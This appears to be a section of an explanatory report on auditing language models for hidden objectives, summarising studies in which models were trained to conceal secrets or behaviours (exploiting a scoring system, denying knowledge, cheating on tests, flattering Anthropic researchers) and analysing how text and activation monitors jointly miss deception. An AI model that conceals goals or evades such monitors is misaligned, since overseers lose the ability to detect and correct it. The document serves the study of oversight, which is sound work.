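Researchers have tested how much each channel contributes by giving investigators different kinds of access to a model and counting what they discover. In a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, four teams of people examined a model that had learned to exploit its scoring system and conceal this, and three found the hidden objective. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so later studies mostly use language models as investigators.

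Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact and deny knowing it. One hid what it had learned about the user's gender, much like the model that Cooney and colleagues later trained. In some cases its activations contained strong signals for "female" while it denied knowing the user's gender. A small language model acting as auditor guessed the secrets more often when it received words or features recovered from the activations than when it read only the conversation.

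Methods that used only text did better still. When the researchers wrote the start of a reply or a user's message and had the model finish it, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time with two of the three kinds of secret. The activations were sometimes ambiguous, with signals for both genders at once. An earlier draft reported much better results for reading activations in the models with a secret word. The researchers had trained those models on narrow data, which left artificial traces in the activations. The advantage disappeared once they mixed unrelated conversations into the training data.

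Experimenters had taught all these models their secrets. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead used Chinese models that developers had trained to censor political topics. Two Qwen3 models often made false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answered correctly, so they must have contained the information. The researchers compared the models' answers to 90 questions with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model.

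The best way to detect the false answers was to show them to the same censored model as though another model had written them. Its judgments were nearly as accurate as those of an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated examples took less compute and did about as well on the smaller Qwen model, but worse on the larger one. When asked whether its last answer was inaccurate, the smaller model said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The researchers excluded answers that were hard to classify, which probably makes every method look better than it would in practice. No technique for getting honest answers removed all the falsehoods.

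Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the broadest comparison. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained the models not to admit to it. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of replying to a user. Tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. The table gives the average effect of five such tools.

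| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to deny it | Success with the activation tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | From examples of denials | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| From sample conversations | From examples of denials | About 34% either way |
| From documents describing it | From examples of denials, with confessions penalised | 3.5 points lower |
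| From sample conversations | From examples of denials, with confessions penalised | 3.8 points lower |

In one version of a model that argued against regulating AI, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with the best text tools. No activation tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the investigator had that model write the user's side of the conversation, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in up to 15 of 16 runs.

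These studies don't support a simple rule that internals reveal what text conceals. They may understate the value of internals, though. A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that text-based methods do well in experiments because researchers put little effort into polishing what their models write. Companies put in a great deal, so the text of a commercial product might be less revealing than its activations. Nanda agreed in principle. The studies may also overstate the value of internals. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that brief, narrow training changes a small and readable part of a network, which may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults emerge gradually.

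### What a second channel adds

Suppose text-based monitoring and a reading of the activations each miss 10% of deceptive reports. If their mistakes are independent, the fraction that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so adding the second channel cuts the misses by a factor of ten.

Now suppose that half of each channel's misses come from one shared cause, which defeats both at once. This happens in 5% of deceptive reports. In the other 95%, each channel still misses some reports for reasons of its own, at a rate q that has to bring its total to 10%:

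0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10, so q = 0.0526.

The chance that both miss is then

0.05 + 0.95 × q² = 0.0526, or about 5.3%.

The second channel has cut the misses only by about half. The next table gives the results of some further changes.

| Change | Both miss, independent errors | Both miss, half of the original misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5.3% |
| Text weakens and misses 40% | 4% | 6.8% |
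| A third channel joins, with the same 10% miss rate and the same shared cause if there is one | 0.1% (all three) | 5.0% (all three) |
| Each channel halves the misses that are its own | 0.25% (all misses halved) | 5.1% |
| The shared cause becomes half as common | No shared cause | 2.8% |

If the two channels' errors are independent, a weaker text channel quadruples the number of deceptive reports that get through. If the errors share a cause, the weaker channel matters less, because that cause was already letting most of those reports through. Adding a third channel or improving the first two does almost nothing while the shared cause remains, so a developer with limited money would do better to look for that cause.

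The calculation assumes that reviewers investigate whenever either channel raises an alarm, which also produces more false alarms. If each channel wrongly flags 1% of honest reports, the hospital's reviewers would have about 20 false alarms per 1,000 honest reports, instead of 10 with one channel. If they investigated only when both channels raised an alarm, they would have almost no false alarms, provided the false alarms are independent. But they would miss any deceptive report that either channel missed, which is 19% of deceptive reports if the misses are independent and about 15% with the shared cause.

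### Causes the channels could share

No one has measured how often the two channels miss the same deceptions in a leading model, but the experiments suggest some likely causes.

Human judgement is the most obvious source of error that both channels could share. Suppose nobody can open the meters from past trials, so the hospital trains its probe on the reviewers' verdicts. Suppose also that the company trained the system on ratings from similar reviewers. When reviewers wrongly accept a drug, the report will endorse it and the probe will score the meters as sound. The text and the probe would both be human simulators, and their agreement would show only that they had learned from similar people.

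Networks don't copy every mistake in their training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's answers and corrected some of the errors in them. The errors most likely to survive are systematic ones that a simple rule can reproduce, such as agreeing with the user. Two channels trained on the same judgements would tend to share those errors. Harris and colleagues added to each training prompt a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed, then told the finished model that its evaluator couldn't be swayed at all. A small model trained this way accepted users' wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without the descriptions, but three of the nine training runs did not benefit.

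Sometimes there may be nothing for either channel to find. When Cywiński and colleagues asked their models directly for a secret, a model could refuse without using the secret, so the refusal contained no information about it, and often the activations didn't either. If the hospital's system had learned never to mention wards, both channels might miss the omission for the same reason.

An investigator who interprets the evidence from both channels can also be a shared source of error. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models cheated on programming tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competition problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this plainly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. A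 hospital that gave one language model both the reports and the probe's scores could lose much of the benefit of having two channels.

### Questioning a model while changing its activations

A person could also use both channels at once. Kim and colleagues propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers talk with a model while they delete or strengthen parts of its internal computation, and ask it to explain what changed. They compare this with surgeons who talk to a patient during brain surgery to learn what each area does. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes the researchers made themselves.

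At the hospital, researchers who swapped "faulty" for "sound" could also ask the system to explain its forecast. Suppose the swap changes the forecast, but the system gives the same reason before and after, that the patient is getting used to the cuff. The forecast must then have depended on something the explanation omits, though this wouldn't establish deception. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would fail the same test.

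Kim and colleagues present this as a hypothetical example and accept that methods relying on a model's cooperation may be wrong for a deceptive one. The nearest experiments have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues added a pattern associated with honesty to their models' activations and showed the investigator the replies with and without it. The investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed up those confessions. Cywiński and colleagues added random noise to the activations to try to disrupt the concealment, but it barely helped.

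Changing a model's activations can still be useful for a narrower purpose. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a 2025 talk, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being tested, where adding a simple pattern to the activations worked better than more complex methods. To use such changes when questioning a model, researchers would need a comparison, such as the same change made in a version of the model that has nothing to hide. They could then disregard any confession that both versions make.

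### When the channels agree or disagree

Suppose that 1 in 20 AI systems slants its reports, and that a hospital checks its system with both channels at the miss and false-alarm rates above. If the text looks clean, the chance that the system is deceptive falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 190. A clean reading of the activations lowers it further, to about 1 in 1,900 if the errors are independent but only about 1 in 350 if half the misses are shared. In the second case, a hospital that assumed independence would underestimate the chance of deception by a factor of more than five.

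Agreement also doesn't show that the report is correct. If the records leave out the wards, the system will make an honest mistake and neither channel will reveal it. The hospital would have learned only that the system probably wrote what it had concluded. Agreement is more persuasive when the two channels could fail in different ways, for example if the probe learned from engineers who opened meters and the text monitor from reviewers' corrections.

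Disagreement between the channels doesn't show which one is wrong. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' reader described a suspicion of being tested that Claude's text didn't mention, the text might have left it out or the reader might have invented it. Korbak and colleagues suggest checking whether the words that a text monitor marks as important also stand out in methods that read the activations. If they don't, the written reasoning may have had little to do with the answer, or the tools may have missed the connection. At the hospital, the report that the meter is sound conflicts with the probe score of 0.93, and the engineers can find out which is right by opening the meter.
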